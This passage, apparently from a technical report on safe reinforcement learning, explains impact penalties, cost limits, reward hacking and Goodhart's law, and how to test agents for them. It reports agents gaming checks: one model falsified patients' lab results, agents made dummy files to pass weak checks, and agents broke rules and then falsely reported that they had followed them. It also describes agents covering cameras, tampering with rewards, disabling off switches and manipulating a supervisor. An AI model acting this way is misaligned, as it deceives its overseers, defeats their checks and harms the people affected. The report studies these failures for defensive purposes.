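| Running robot with a speed limit | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |

CSPO earned the most reward within the limit on the two navigation tasks, where the PID version earned less than a third as much. On the running task the PID version did better, and CSPO stayed more than a third below its cost limit. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running, so the method still needed tuning. They propose a version that adjusts α to the size of the violation.

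### Agents that stop trying

An agent may stay idle because the penalty is too high or because training went wrong. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. The agent learned to step back and forth between two or three squares near the start and did not reliably reach the goal. It stopped exploring because it had learned from its early failures that every square was dangerous.

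When the researchers told the agent how far it was from the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal under the same penalty. Staying idle was therefore not the best policy at that weight, and lowering the weight would not have fixed the actual problem, which was the agent's lack of information. Since a real agent seldom has this information, Mani and colleagues train a second network to predict how many steps away the nearest danger is, using everything the agent has experienced so far. Adding this prediction to the agent's input made several existing methods safer during training and faster to learn.

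With a limit, the designer can also watch the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the limit. With an inaction baseline, this warning may never appear, because doing nothing causes no deviation and so meets every limit. If the designer sets B too low for the task, the multiplier can stop growing while the robot stands in the hall with the box.

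## Testing an agent for these failures

An agent can earn high task reward at low measured cost while it undoes its own work, blocks what people are doing or shifts harm to where it isn't measured. To catch this, a designer has to measure something besides reward and that cost, then change one thing at a time to find the cause.

### Scoring the agent

Before training, the designer should write down the intended outcome without referring to the penalty or the cost. For the household robot, the box should be in the kitchen, the vase whole, the front door shut and the resident's lunch eaten. The designer should also state which of its own effects the robot should undo. Doing this early makes it harder to excuse whatever the robot ends up doing. But a designer who forgot the flower bed when writing the reward will probably forget it here too.

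The next step is to turn the description into a score that the agent never sees. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, restrict their side-effect score to testing, because an agent trained on it would fit that score without solving the general problem. A designer who tries twenty penalty weights and keeps the one with the best hidden score is also doing a weak form of training on it, so the final measurement should use new worlds.

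The designer then trains another agent with no safety term. If both agents break the vase, the safety term did not prevent the damage. If only the agent with the safety term breaks it, the term probably caused the damage. In the Sushi experiment, this comparison showed that a starting-state penalty was worse than no penalty. Rare failures take many episodes to find. Even 300 episodes without a failure only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

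### Varying the safety term

Training the agent at several penalty weights helps distinguish carelessness from a bad incentive. A robot that breaks a vase to save time stops doing so as the weight rises. Offsetting instead starts as the weight rises. In the constructed vase example, with a cost of 1 for each extra step, it appears only at intermediate weights, so testing only βd = 0.1 and βd = 100 would miss it. With a cost limit, the designer can tighten the limit in stages and watch for the same change.

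The most direct check on an impact penalty is to change only the baseline. If the agent stops taking the diner's lunch after the starting-state baseline is replaced with an inaction baseline, the old baseline caused the interference. If it stops putting the vase back after the inaction baseline is replaced with the stepwise baseline, the penalty caused the offsetting. The swap can hide other faults, because the stepwise baseline also removes the agent's reason to shut the front door.

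An agent with only a cost limit has no baseline to change, but the designer can test it by measuring the cost with a different sensor. If a second camera records breakages that the first one missed, the robot has broken things in the first camera's blind spot, though not necessarily on purpose. The test will miss any breakages that neither camera can detect.

### Changing the situation

Many test episodes end when the agent reaches its goal, which leaves no time for offsetting. The designer should keep the episode running after the agent has collected its reward, in training as well as in testing, because an agent that has never experienced this period hasn't learned which actions earn reward in it. Removing the agent at the end and letting the world run on also reveals delayed harm, such as a vase still falling from a balcony, but only if the harm happens within the extra time. *Safety Aware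 Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that in a changing environment, small variations can grow for many steps after an episode ends.

To test for interference, the designer adds a person or another agent with their own errand and measures how often they finish it with and without the robot present. A scripted person is enough to expose a robot that takes sandwiches, but the person must react to the robot to expose one that restrains people to avoid being penalized for their reactions. In an Alignment Forum post, Schimpf and Fluri argue that other agents also affect the baseline, which weakens any safety guarantee that depends on it.

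To test for cost gaming, the designer logs as many variables outside the cost signal as possible and compares each one between runs with and without the cost limit. If a variable gets worse when the limit is added, such as the number of trampled flowers, this suggests that the agent has moved the harm. With 1,000 variables and a 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will appear to change by chance. Only two or three of those will appear to change again when the test is repeated on new runs, while real effects should mostly reappear. In the cleaning gridworld, logging all the dirt in the house would expose a robot that pushed it under a cupboard, but the test would miss harm to anything that isn't logged.

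### Four cases to work through on paper

Some faults are easier to find by reasoning about a simple case than by training an agent.

An agent is building a nuclear power plant that will start running by itself once the reactor is installed, and will release radiation unless safety features are added. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, an agent that installs the reactor first is penalized for the radiation at that step and, as with the front door, gets no reward for preventing the harm afterwards. If it installs the safety features first, it is never penalized for radiation. An agent that plans well therefore chooses the safe order and appears to pass the test. But if it discovers the danger only after installing the reactor, the penalty gives it no reason to add the safety features. A designer should therefore start some test episodes partway through the task, such as after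 the reactor is installed but before the safety features are.

In another test, an agent has to cool a data centre. The weather is chaotic, so anything the agent does eventually moves nearly every air molecule on Earth. It can cool the building normally for a reward of 1, or start an ice age, which is more efficient and earns 1.1. If the deviation measure counts displaced molecules, both actions have about the same deviation d, and the returns are 1 − βd and 1.1 − βd. The agent therefore prefers the ice age at every weight β low enough for it to act at all. A measure based on average regional temperatures would separate the two actions. This case tests the deviation measure, and changing the baseline or the weight would not help.

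A third agent receives one task a day and predicts that its supervisor will probably ask for something drastic tomorrow. It can wait, or it can manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table instead. With an inaction baseline, manipulation lowers the penalty if it changes the world less than the drastic task would. The effect of a stepwise baseline is harder to judge, because the agent would be penalized for the manipulation itself, but if it plans several days ahead, it may still prefer that penalty to the one for tomorrow's task. Most designers would want the agent not to manipulate the supervisor, at least if they trust the supervisor more than the penalty.

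The right answer is less clear when a machine makes breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. Without the machine, Charlie would eat apricots and then vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, but would vote for Bob after eating them. An impact penalty typically makes the machine serve apricots, because a different winner is a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein think it should serve the biscuits. The objection is that an agent free to tip many close decisions could gain a great deal of influence. The designer has to decide which breakfast counts as a failure before testing, because an experiment can't settle that.

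### SafeLife

SafeLife was an early attempt to run such tests in larger worlds. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones, and then leaves through an exit. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are easy to ruin. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random, so the yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance.

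To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley ran each level without the agent for as long as the agent had played, then continued for 1,000 more steps and averaged where the cells were. They also ran 1,000 steps from the state the agent left behind and took the same average. The hidden score is the earth mover's distance between the two averages, roughly the work needed to rearrange one pattern into the other.

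They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives their results for removing patterns in levels with spawners, averaged over 100 fixed levels that each agent played ten times. All columns except length are fractions of the maximum.

| Penalty weight | Task completed | Length in steps | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
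|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At a weight of 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns rose tenfold because the agent destroyed newly grown cells to bring the level closer to its starting state. This is interference, in a much larger world than Sushi. The agent still completed almost as much of the task as before and did slightly less damage to green patterns, so a designer who looked only at those two results would have called the penalty a modest success. The yellow score is lower in the last row because the agent had almost stopped doing its task, and those patterns score about 0.1 even when nobody touches them.

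The effect was weaker when the task was to build patterns. Yellow disruption stayed near 0.1 for penalty weights up to 1.0 and reached 0.27 at 1.5. In levels without spawners, the penalty reduced damage somewhat. When the task was to remove patterns, a weight of 1.0 cut green damage from 0.27 to 0.19 but also lowered the completed share of the task from 0.76 to 0.70.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

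Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced the starting-state penalty with attainable utility and the stepwise inaction baseline. SafeLife has billions of states, so they could not use many random auxiliary jobs as they had in small gridworlds. Instead, an agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. The only auxiliary job was to make that number high. They spent the next million steps learning how well the agent could do that job from each state. Only then did they train it with the penalty, gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

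They compared the result with an agent that had no penalty, usually after five million steps of training in total.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

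This was progress, since an auxiliary job that carried no information about green cells still protected them. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the main comparison tested agents in the levels they had trained in, and the same settings left just over half of the side effects in a separate sweep on the first task. The agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

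Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a starting-state penalty. These agents caused fewer side effects than attainable utility agents on two of the three tasks without spawners, but earned less reward. In levels without spawners, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the penalty was nearly the same as the hidden score. A test this similar to the penalty makes the penalty look better than it is. In levels with spawners, the starting-state agent usually earned no reward.

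The hidden score in this study covered only green cells, so it could not show interference with yellow ones. The experiment also did not test for offsetting, which the stepwise baseline should discourage anyway.

### Work since 2020

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* used SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent meant to carry over to new tasks and levels. Five years later, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, mainly because they require the designer to observe the state of the world. Schimpf and Fluri add that the agent must explore before it can estimate reachability or attainable utility, and it can do harm while exploring. In the SafeLife experiment, the penalty did not influence training for the first 1.1 million steps.

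*Learning to Undo* (2025) again uses small worlds and penalizes actions that the agent estimates to be hard to reverse. When an outcome falls far enough below expectations, the method returns the agent to its previous state. This is easy in a simulator but impossible in a real house after a vase breaks.

Other work applies these ideas to language models while they are in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested its version of the attainable utility penalty on coding tasks and text-based games, and the violation rate was close to the chosen target in both. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent but does not train a model. It gives developers a shared vocabulary for labeling how reversible each of an agent's tool calls is, so software can check the label before the call runs.

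### Language-model agents under stated rules

Rules for language-model agents are usually written in natural language. An agent can break such a rule openly, for example by making a payment without a required signature. It can also meet the letter of the rule while the harm continues, for example by creating an empty safety log because the checking program only looks for a file with that name. Only this second kind of failure is cost gaming, but most benchmarks measure open violations.

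*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) mixes the two. Its 40 scenarios give an agent a computer, a set of rules and a performance target that conflicts with the rules. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Some scenarios also contain weak checks that an agent can satisfy with dummy files.

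Each scenario has one version in which the agent is told to meet the target and another in which it only has an incentive to do so. Four language models judged the runs, and Li and colleagues counted a run as misaligned if the median judgement was an intentional violation. Across 12 models, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 per cent. Zero violations in 40 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8 per cent. The reported rates combine falsified data with exploited loopholes, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how common cost gaming is.

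*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will openly choose a harmful option. Each of its 2,440 questions puts the model in charge of an operation and offers two options, one that meets its goal and one that avoids harm. In 1,428 questions the harm falls on people. In the other 1,012 it falls on cheap, replaceable objects, and a sensible model should accept it. These questions serve as a control, like checking whether a penalized agent still does its job.

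Among the 2025 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96 per cent of questions but accepted damage to objects in only 13 per cent. GPT-4o avoided harming people in 44 per cent and accepted damage to objects in 97 per cent. When told that nothing mattered except the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harming people in under 1 per cent of questions, down from 56 per cent. Each question had two fixed options, so the models could not look for a loophole, and they did not have to carry out the option they chose.

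*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out tasks in seven simulated organisations with staff directories, documents and chat. In each of its 97 scenarios, the agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. The researchers placed the same rule either in an internal document or in the user's instructions. In half of the main runs, they also made the agent persistent by telling it not to stop until it had finished and sending it back to work up to six times. The average violation rates for 12 open models were as follows.

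| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

With persistence, 98.3 per cent of the document-rule violations came after the rule section had appeared on the agent's screen. Violation rates for these rules ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues scored violations by checking in code whether a protected item had changed. This measures open rule-breaking without relying on the agent's own report, which can be false. In a sample of 20 violations by Gemma 4 26B, 12 final reports falsely stated that the agent had followed the rule.

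*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to an audit of side effects. It gives 11 models 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks, lists the changes each user has authorized, and checks the record of everything the agent changed. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes happened because the agent guessed when a request was ambiguous. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate for successful runs falls to 4.1 per cent. The method measures permission rather than harm, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket also counts as a violation.

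None of these benchmarks tests for offsetting, because the agents have no impact penalty and so no incentive to undo finished work. Some can detect interference in a broad sense. *Unfinished-Bench* includes 14 scenarios about disrupting things that other people's work depends on, such as another team's running job, and *ClashBench* measures such conflicts. But in both, the agent interferes to finish its task, not to lower a penalty. A designer could test a penalty's effect by telling a language-model agent to change as little as possible, leaving the session open after the task is done, and letting a colleague edit the same files. Running the same tasks without the instruction would show whether the instruction had made the agent revert its own work or the colleague's.

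### From symptom to repair

Several of these failures produce similar behavior, so the table pairs each symptom with the check that best identifies its cause. Most of the repairs have drawbacks, and the designer should repeat the tests after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Decisive check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks other people's changes | Starting-state baseline | Swap in an inaction baseline | Keep the inaction baseline |
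| Agent undoes its finished job | Inaction baseline with a one-off reward | Continue after the reward; swap in the stepwise baseline | Reward the completed state, or use the stepwise baseline |
| Agent leaves its own delayed harm in place | Stepwise baseline | Start with the harm under way; measure from the start of the episode | Inaction baseline, with reward for the completed state |
| Agent disables its off switch | Deviation measure ignores gains | Count all changes | Penalize gains as well as losses |
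| Cost is low but the hidden score is bad | Loophole or blind sensor | Add an independent sensor; inspect the runs | Rewrite the cost signal or protect the sensor |
| New harm appears under a cost limit | Harm has moved outside the cost | Compare logged variables with and without the limit | Add the missing cost; consider an impact penalty |
| Average cost is fine but some episodes are terrible | Good episodes offset bad ones | Examine the worst episodes | Limit each episode or the tail |
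| Agent does nothing | Weight too high, limit too low or poor exploration | Relax the safety term; give the agent better information about danger | Change whichever restored the task |

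## Whether these failures are all cases of Goodhart's law

Interference, offsetting and cost gaming are all cases of Goodhart's law in the loose sense that the agent improves a safety measure while defeating its purpose. Only some of these failures fit the stricter sense, in which a measure works at first and then fails because someone optimises it. This matters because people who invoke the law usually recommend optimising less hard or measuring better, and neither would stop a robot whose penalty is measured against the starting state from taking a diner's lunch.

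### The original remark and the four types

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had based monetary targets on past statistical relationships, which had then broken down. Goodhart said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, in an account reproduced in *goodharts law* (2018). *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularities were real but depended on the institutions of the period when the data were collected.

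In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four types and acknowledge that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

A regressional effect comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest proxy score also selects for large positive errors. Suppose the goal and the error both follow bell curves with mean 0 and the same spread. An option with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected goal value of only 2. It is still a better choice than an option that scores 3, so the designer loses nothing by choosing it. Every inexact proxy has this effect.

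An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so its highest readings don't predict wind damage as lower ones do.

In a causal Goodhart effect, someone's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching the pupils anything.

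An adversarial effect involves another party with different goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them and collect the money.

### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, a 2019 post by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, sorts faults in an agent's objective by these types. It compares the designer's true objective with the stated one.

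Side effects count as cases of extremal Goodhart. The stated objective does not depend on some features of the outcome, such as whether a vase is broken, so far more outcomes are optimal under it than under the true objective, and the agent may settle on any of them. Specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend, is also extremal. In a boat race game, for instance, an agent scored more by circling and hitting the same reward blocks than by following the track.

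Tampering counts as a causal case of Goodhart's law, because the agent changes something that affects the stated objective without affecting the true one. In a gridworld where the task is to deliver diamonds, an agent can alter the reward function so that it gives reward for delivering rocks. Interfering with the agent's observations is also tampering, so covering a camera would be a causal case too.

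The regressional type covers the gap between what the designer wants and the best objective the chosen formalism can express. Krakovna and Kumar are not sure this is the right boundary, since a poor formalism can also produce systematic errors of the extremal type. They are also unsure where adversarial effects belong, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the two objectives.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt the distinction between tampering and other failures as well. If the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise all of it, so tampering would be one more behaviour that the designer failed to penalise.

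The 2019 post lists impact measures as one remedy for side effects but does not classify the failures these measures can cause. To classify interference and offsetting, we have to treat the safety term itself as the proxy.

### The case for one phenomenon

In each failure, an optimiser exploits a difference between the safety term the designer wrote and the one they meant. A robot that takes the sandwich or puts the vase back moves the world closer to the baseline without preventing any damage, and one that covers a camera lowers only the number of recorded breakages.

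*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states this view for language models. It defines a proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation makes a model more likely to produce outputs with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that the gap widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimiser's intent.

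The strongest support comes from a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. By the theorem, when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return.

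Two rewards that are unhackable when the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms can become hackable when it acts randomly. Suppose a designer wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each at 1. If the stated reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, so the stated and true rewards are a hackable pair. If the stated reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a fixed set of rooms above a better one, because cleaning one more counted room makes up for not cleaning the kitchen. But the robot could also always clean the kitchen and clean the bedroom nine times out of ten, which has a stated value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9 on average. Cleaning only the attic has a stated value of 1 and a true value of 1. The stated reward is higher for the worse policy, so this pair is hackable too.

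The general proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of a policy's occupancy measures. Each reward function therefore has one direction of steepest increase in the space of possible policies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in policy increases expected return under one and decreases it under the other. Such a change still exists when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

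The measured cost and the intended cost are also reward functions with the sign reversed. If neither is the same for every policy, and they don't rank all policies identically, some change of policy lowers the measured cost while raising the intended cost. Skalse and colleagues' result therefore also applies to the cost signal in constrained reinforcement learning, which they mention as a possible alternative to optimising a reward.

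The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current transition. A penalty with an inaction baseline can be written as such a reward only if the designer enlarges the state. The theorem also assumes that the set of policies includes at least one policy along with every policy close to it. If the set is instead finite and its policies don't all behave alike, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to it, but the designer may not have written that second function.

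The definition is also strict. An agent that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would do worse on the stated reward and better on the true one, which is enough to make the two rewards hackable. A dishwashing agent is unlikely to discover that policy, so Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small gridworlds, cliff walks, trees and random environments, drew pairs of reward functions at random, and built proxies between the two. They then solved for policies under increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best policy for the proxy. The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

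Their explanation is geometric, and a made-up example illustrates it. Suppose a robot delivers its box on a share x of its trips and cuts across a flower bed on a share y, and every combination of x and y from 0 to 1 is possible. The stated score is x + y, because the shortcut saves time. The designer's true score is 2x − y. Training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the stated score fastest.

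| Stage | x | y | Stated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Every box delivered | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first, deliveries and trampling rise equally, and the gain from deliveries outweighs the damage to the flowers. Once the robot has delivered every box, it can raise the stated reward only by trampling more flowers, so the true reward falls. In a larger problem, training reaches many such boundaries, and at each one it may turn in a direction that lowers the true reward. The risk grows as training continues, and it is smaller when the stated and true reward functions point in similar directions.

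Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward)

where distance and length refer to the space of occupancy measures. In the example the angle is about 72 degrees and the threshold is about 1.34. The stated score rises by 1.41 per unit of distance until the robot delivers every box, and by 1 after that, so training stops just before the flowers start to suffer for nothing.

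The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss arises because the rule has to prevent a drop in every possible true reward within the angle. If the designer had wanted x + 2y, stopping at the same point would have left the true reward at 2.4 when it could have risen to 3.

The guarantee no longer holds if the designer's bound on the angle is too small. The study also assumed finite environments and used random reward functions, so 19.3 per cent does not estimate how often an impact penalty or a cost limit fails.

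### The case for several

Interference and offsetting occur even when measurement is perfect. The gridworld agents of Krakovna and colleagues and the planning agents of Turner and colleagues had exact predictions of what would happen if they did nothing, yet changing the baseline was enough to produce either fault. The penalty was computed correctly, but its formula penalized the agent for someone else eating a meal, or for saving a vase.

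A defender of the single-phenomenon view can reply that an exact reading of the wrong quantity is still a proxy. That is right, and Skalse's theorem covers it. But Goodhart's remark was about a regularity that collapses under pressure, and in Sushi there was no regularity to collapse. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the dish. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the expected penalty in each step after the meal is

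0.5β · (1 − p)

Every increase in p lowers this penalty and deprives the diner more often, so lowering the penalty increases the harm from the first update. The robot in the flower-bed example, by contrast, did some good before it did harm. A starting-state baseline works in a house where only the robot changes anything, but it stops working when a diner arrives, even without any optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal type does not quite fit either, because the agent did not push the world into the region where the penalty fails.

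Offsetting fits the law better. The hidden score might rise from 0 to 50 as an agent learns to lift the vase off the belt, then fall back to 0 as it learns to put the vase back. But putting more pressure on the penalty by raising its weight does not steadily make offsetting worse. In the constructed vase example, the agent stops touching the vase once the weight is high enough. Interference in SafeLife also peaked at a middle weight.

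A formula based only on the state of the house cannot determine which kind of undoing is wrong. Suppose a robot carries a chair out of the hall and later carries it back. Returning the chair is right if the robot moved it to vacuum underneath, but wrong if a resident had asked it to clear the hall. The actual and baseline states are the same in both cases, so a penalty computed from them is also the same. To distinguish the cases, the formula would need information about the task's purpose, which more precise sensors would not supply.

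Covering a sensor and safety hacking are faults of a different kind, because in both cases the designer's rule is sound but the reading is wrong.

Even with a simple sensor fault, the true reward need not rise and then fall as it does in a Goodhart curve. In the cleaning gridworld, the true reward of the agent trained without the cost stayed near zero throughout training. Osei points out that hiding dirt takes a single action, which random exploration easily finds, while an honest delivery takes a long chain of actions. Karwowski and colleagues treat a Goodhart drop as one kind of reward gaming, in which behaviour improves before it deteriorates. By their definition, Osei's agent gamed its reward without a Goodhart drop.

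### Three questions about each failure

A designer can tell these faults apart by asking what would remove them. One possible remedy is weaker optimisation, which means searching less hard for a high score, for example by stopping training early or drawing fewer samples. Another is better measurement, which means recording the same quantity with fewer errors. A third is a different baseline, which means comparing the actual world with another reference state. The classification below is this report's own analysis, although published experiments support several entries.

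| Failure | Does weaker optimisation remove it? | Does better measurement remove it? | Does a different baseline remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the diner's lunch | No | No | Yes |
| Robot puts the saved vase back | Only if training stops in time | No | Yes |
| Robot hides dirt from a sensor | No | Yes | No |
| Selection favours a filter's errors | Partly | Yes | No |
| Robot tramples flowers that no cost covers | Partly | No | No |
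| Cautious answers make up for harmful ones | No | No | No |
| Chemical plant chooses the more toxic process | No | No | No |

A barely trained robot would take the lunch less often, but only because it was not yet responding to the penalty. The penalty does not help the diner at any intermediate amount of training, so the entry is "no". Changing the baseline removes this kind of interference, but the robot still has an incentive to restrain people whose reactions would count against it.

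The entry for a filter is "partly" because drawing fewer samples limits amplification but not contamination. Trampling flowers is similar, because a robot that does not fully maximize speed may walk around them but may also cross them by chance. A sharper camera pointed at the vase will not help, so the designer has to add a cost for flowers or a broader impact penalty.

Weaker optimisation does not prevent safety compensation, which one of Peng and colleagues' starting models already showed. Better measurement does not prevent it either, because correctly measured costs can still cancel out when averaged.

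The chemical plant comes from Lindner and colleagues, who describe an AI system that is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that stands idle. Suppose one process releases 10 tonnes of toxic waste and another releases 12 tonnes of harmless oxygen, with the same production reward P. The returns are

toxic process: P − 10β

harmless process: P − 12β

The toxic process has a higher return than the other process at every positive weight β, although the plant does nothing if β exceeds P/10. Weighing the waste more accurately doesn't change either process's return. Starting the comparison at another moment makes no difference either, because the idle plant releases no waste. The fault is in the deviation measure, which should count harm instead of tonnes.

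### Choosing a repair

The answers help a designer avoid fixes that won't work. Offsetting will continue even with better cameras, and a robot can still cover a camera after the baseline is changed. If neither measurement nor the baseline is at fault, the designer should check which harms the rest of the formula covers, how it weighs them, and how it adds them up.

Weaker optimisation is attractive when nobody knows what the fault is, but it has a drawback, as the stopping rule showed. Whether it is needed depends on the proxy's largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for a proxy that equals the goal plus a random error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selecting for a higher proxy score remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection becomes useless and then harmful. As with the safety filter,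 knowing the average error is not enough to tell which situation applies.

Better measurement can make an agent's behaviour worse. Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic environment, an agent with a powerful physics engine will foresee more differences between acting and doing nothing. Unless the penalty distinguishes important differences from trivial ones, the agent then has a stronger reason to do nothing. They do not recommend weakening the agent's predictions, since it needs them to avoid real harm.

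One fault can also hide another. Suppose a restaurant robot's penalty uses a starting-state baseline and relies on a camera that the robot can easily fool. The robot lets the diner eat and avoids the penalty by holding a picture of the dish in front of the camera. If the designer installs a camera that the robot cannot fool, the robot can avoid the penalty only by taking the dish from the diner. The new camera is still the right repair for the sensor, but it exposes an existing fault in the baseline.

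### Whether a law that covers every case explains any

Broader definitions of Goodhart's law are less useful to a designer. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong about work at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, traces all Goodhart problems to mistaken beliefs about the causal links between what people change, what they want and what they measure. On this account, a Goodhart failure occurs when an intervention's effect on the goal falls short of expectations and, in hindsight, a different intervention would have been better. A gardener who kills a plant by overwatering it meets that description, although no measure became a target. If ordinary mistakes like this count, calling interference a Goodhart failure adds very little.

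The post also separates mistakes about which things affect which, about the form of those effects, and about random variation. The starting-state baseline probably belongs in the first group, because it leaves out people as a cause of change. Classifying it this way suggests a repair, which Goodhart's law alone does not.

Other subdivisions don't fit all of these cases easily. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often interpret reward hacking as Goodhart's law, and cites a division of faulty proxies into three types. Roughly, a misweighting error gives the right things the wrong importance, an ontological error uses the wrong stand-in for a concept, and a scope error covers too small a part of the world. Flowers outside the camera's view are a scope error. A penalty for saving a vase is harder to place, unless a benefit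 with the wrong sign counts as misweighted.

Skalse's theorem is also too general to diagnose these failures. It applies to almost any two rewards that differ, including many pairs where training never goes wrong. In Sushi, the stated penalty differs from the designer's true preferences under both the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline, so the theorem should apply to both, but the agent takes the dish under only one. The theorem still gives good reason to distrust a new safety term before anyone has found a flaw in it, and to test it with a hidden score.

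A designer can test the stricter version of the law by holding the safety term fixed, increasing only the optimisation pressure, and checking whether the hidden score rises and then falls. In a related test by Wachi and colleagues, drawing more answers did harm with one reward model but not with the other. If the hidden score is flat or falls from the start, the designer should suspect the safety term's formula or its sensor before cutting back on training.
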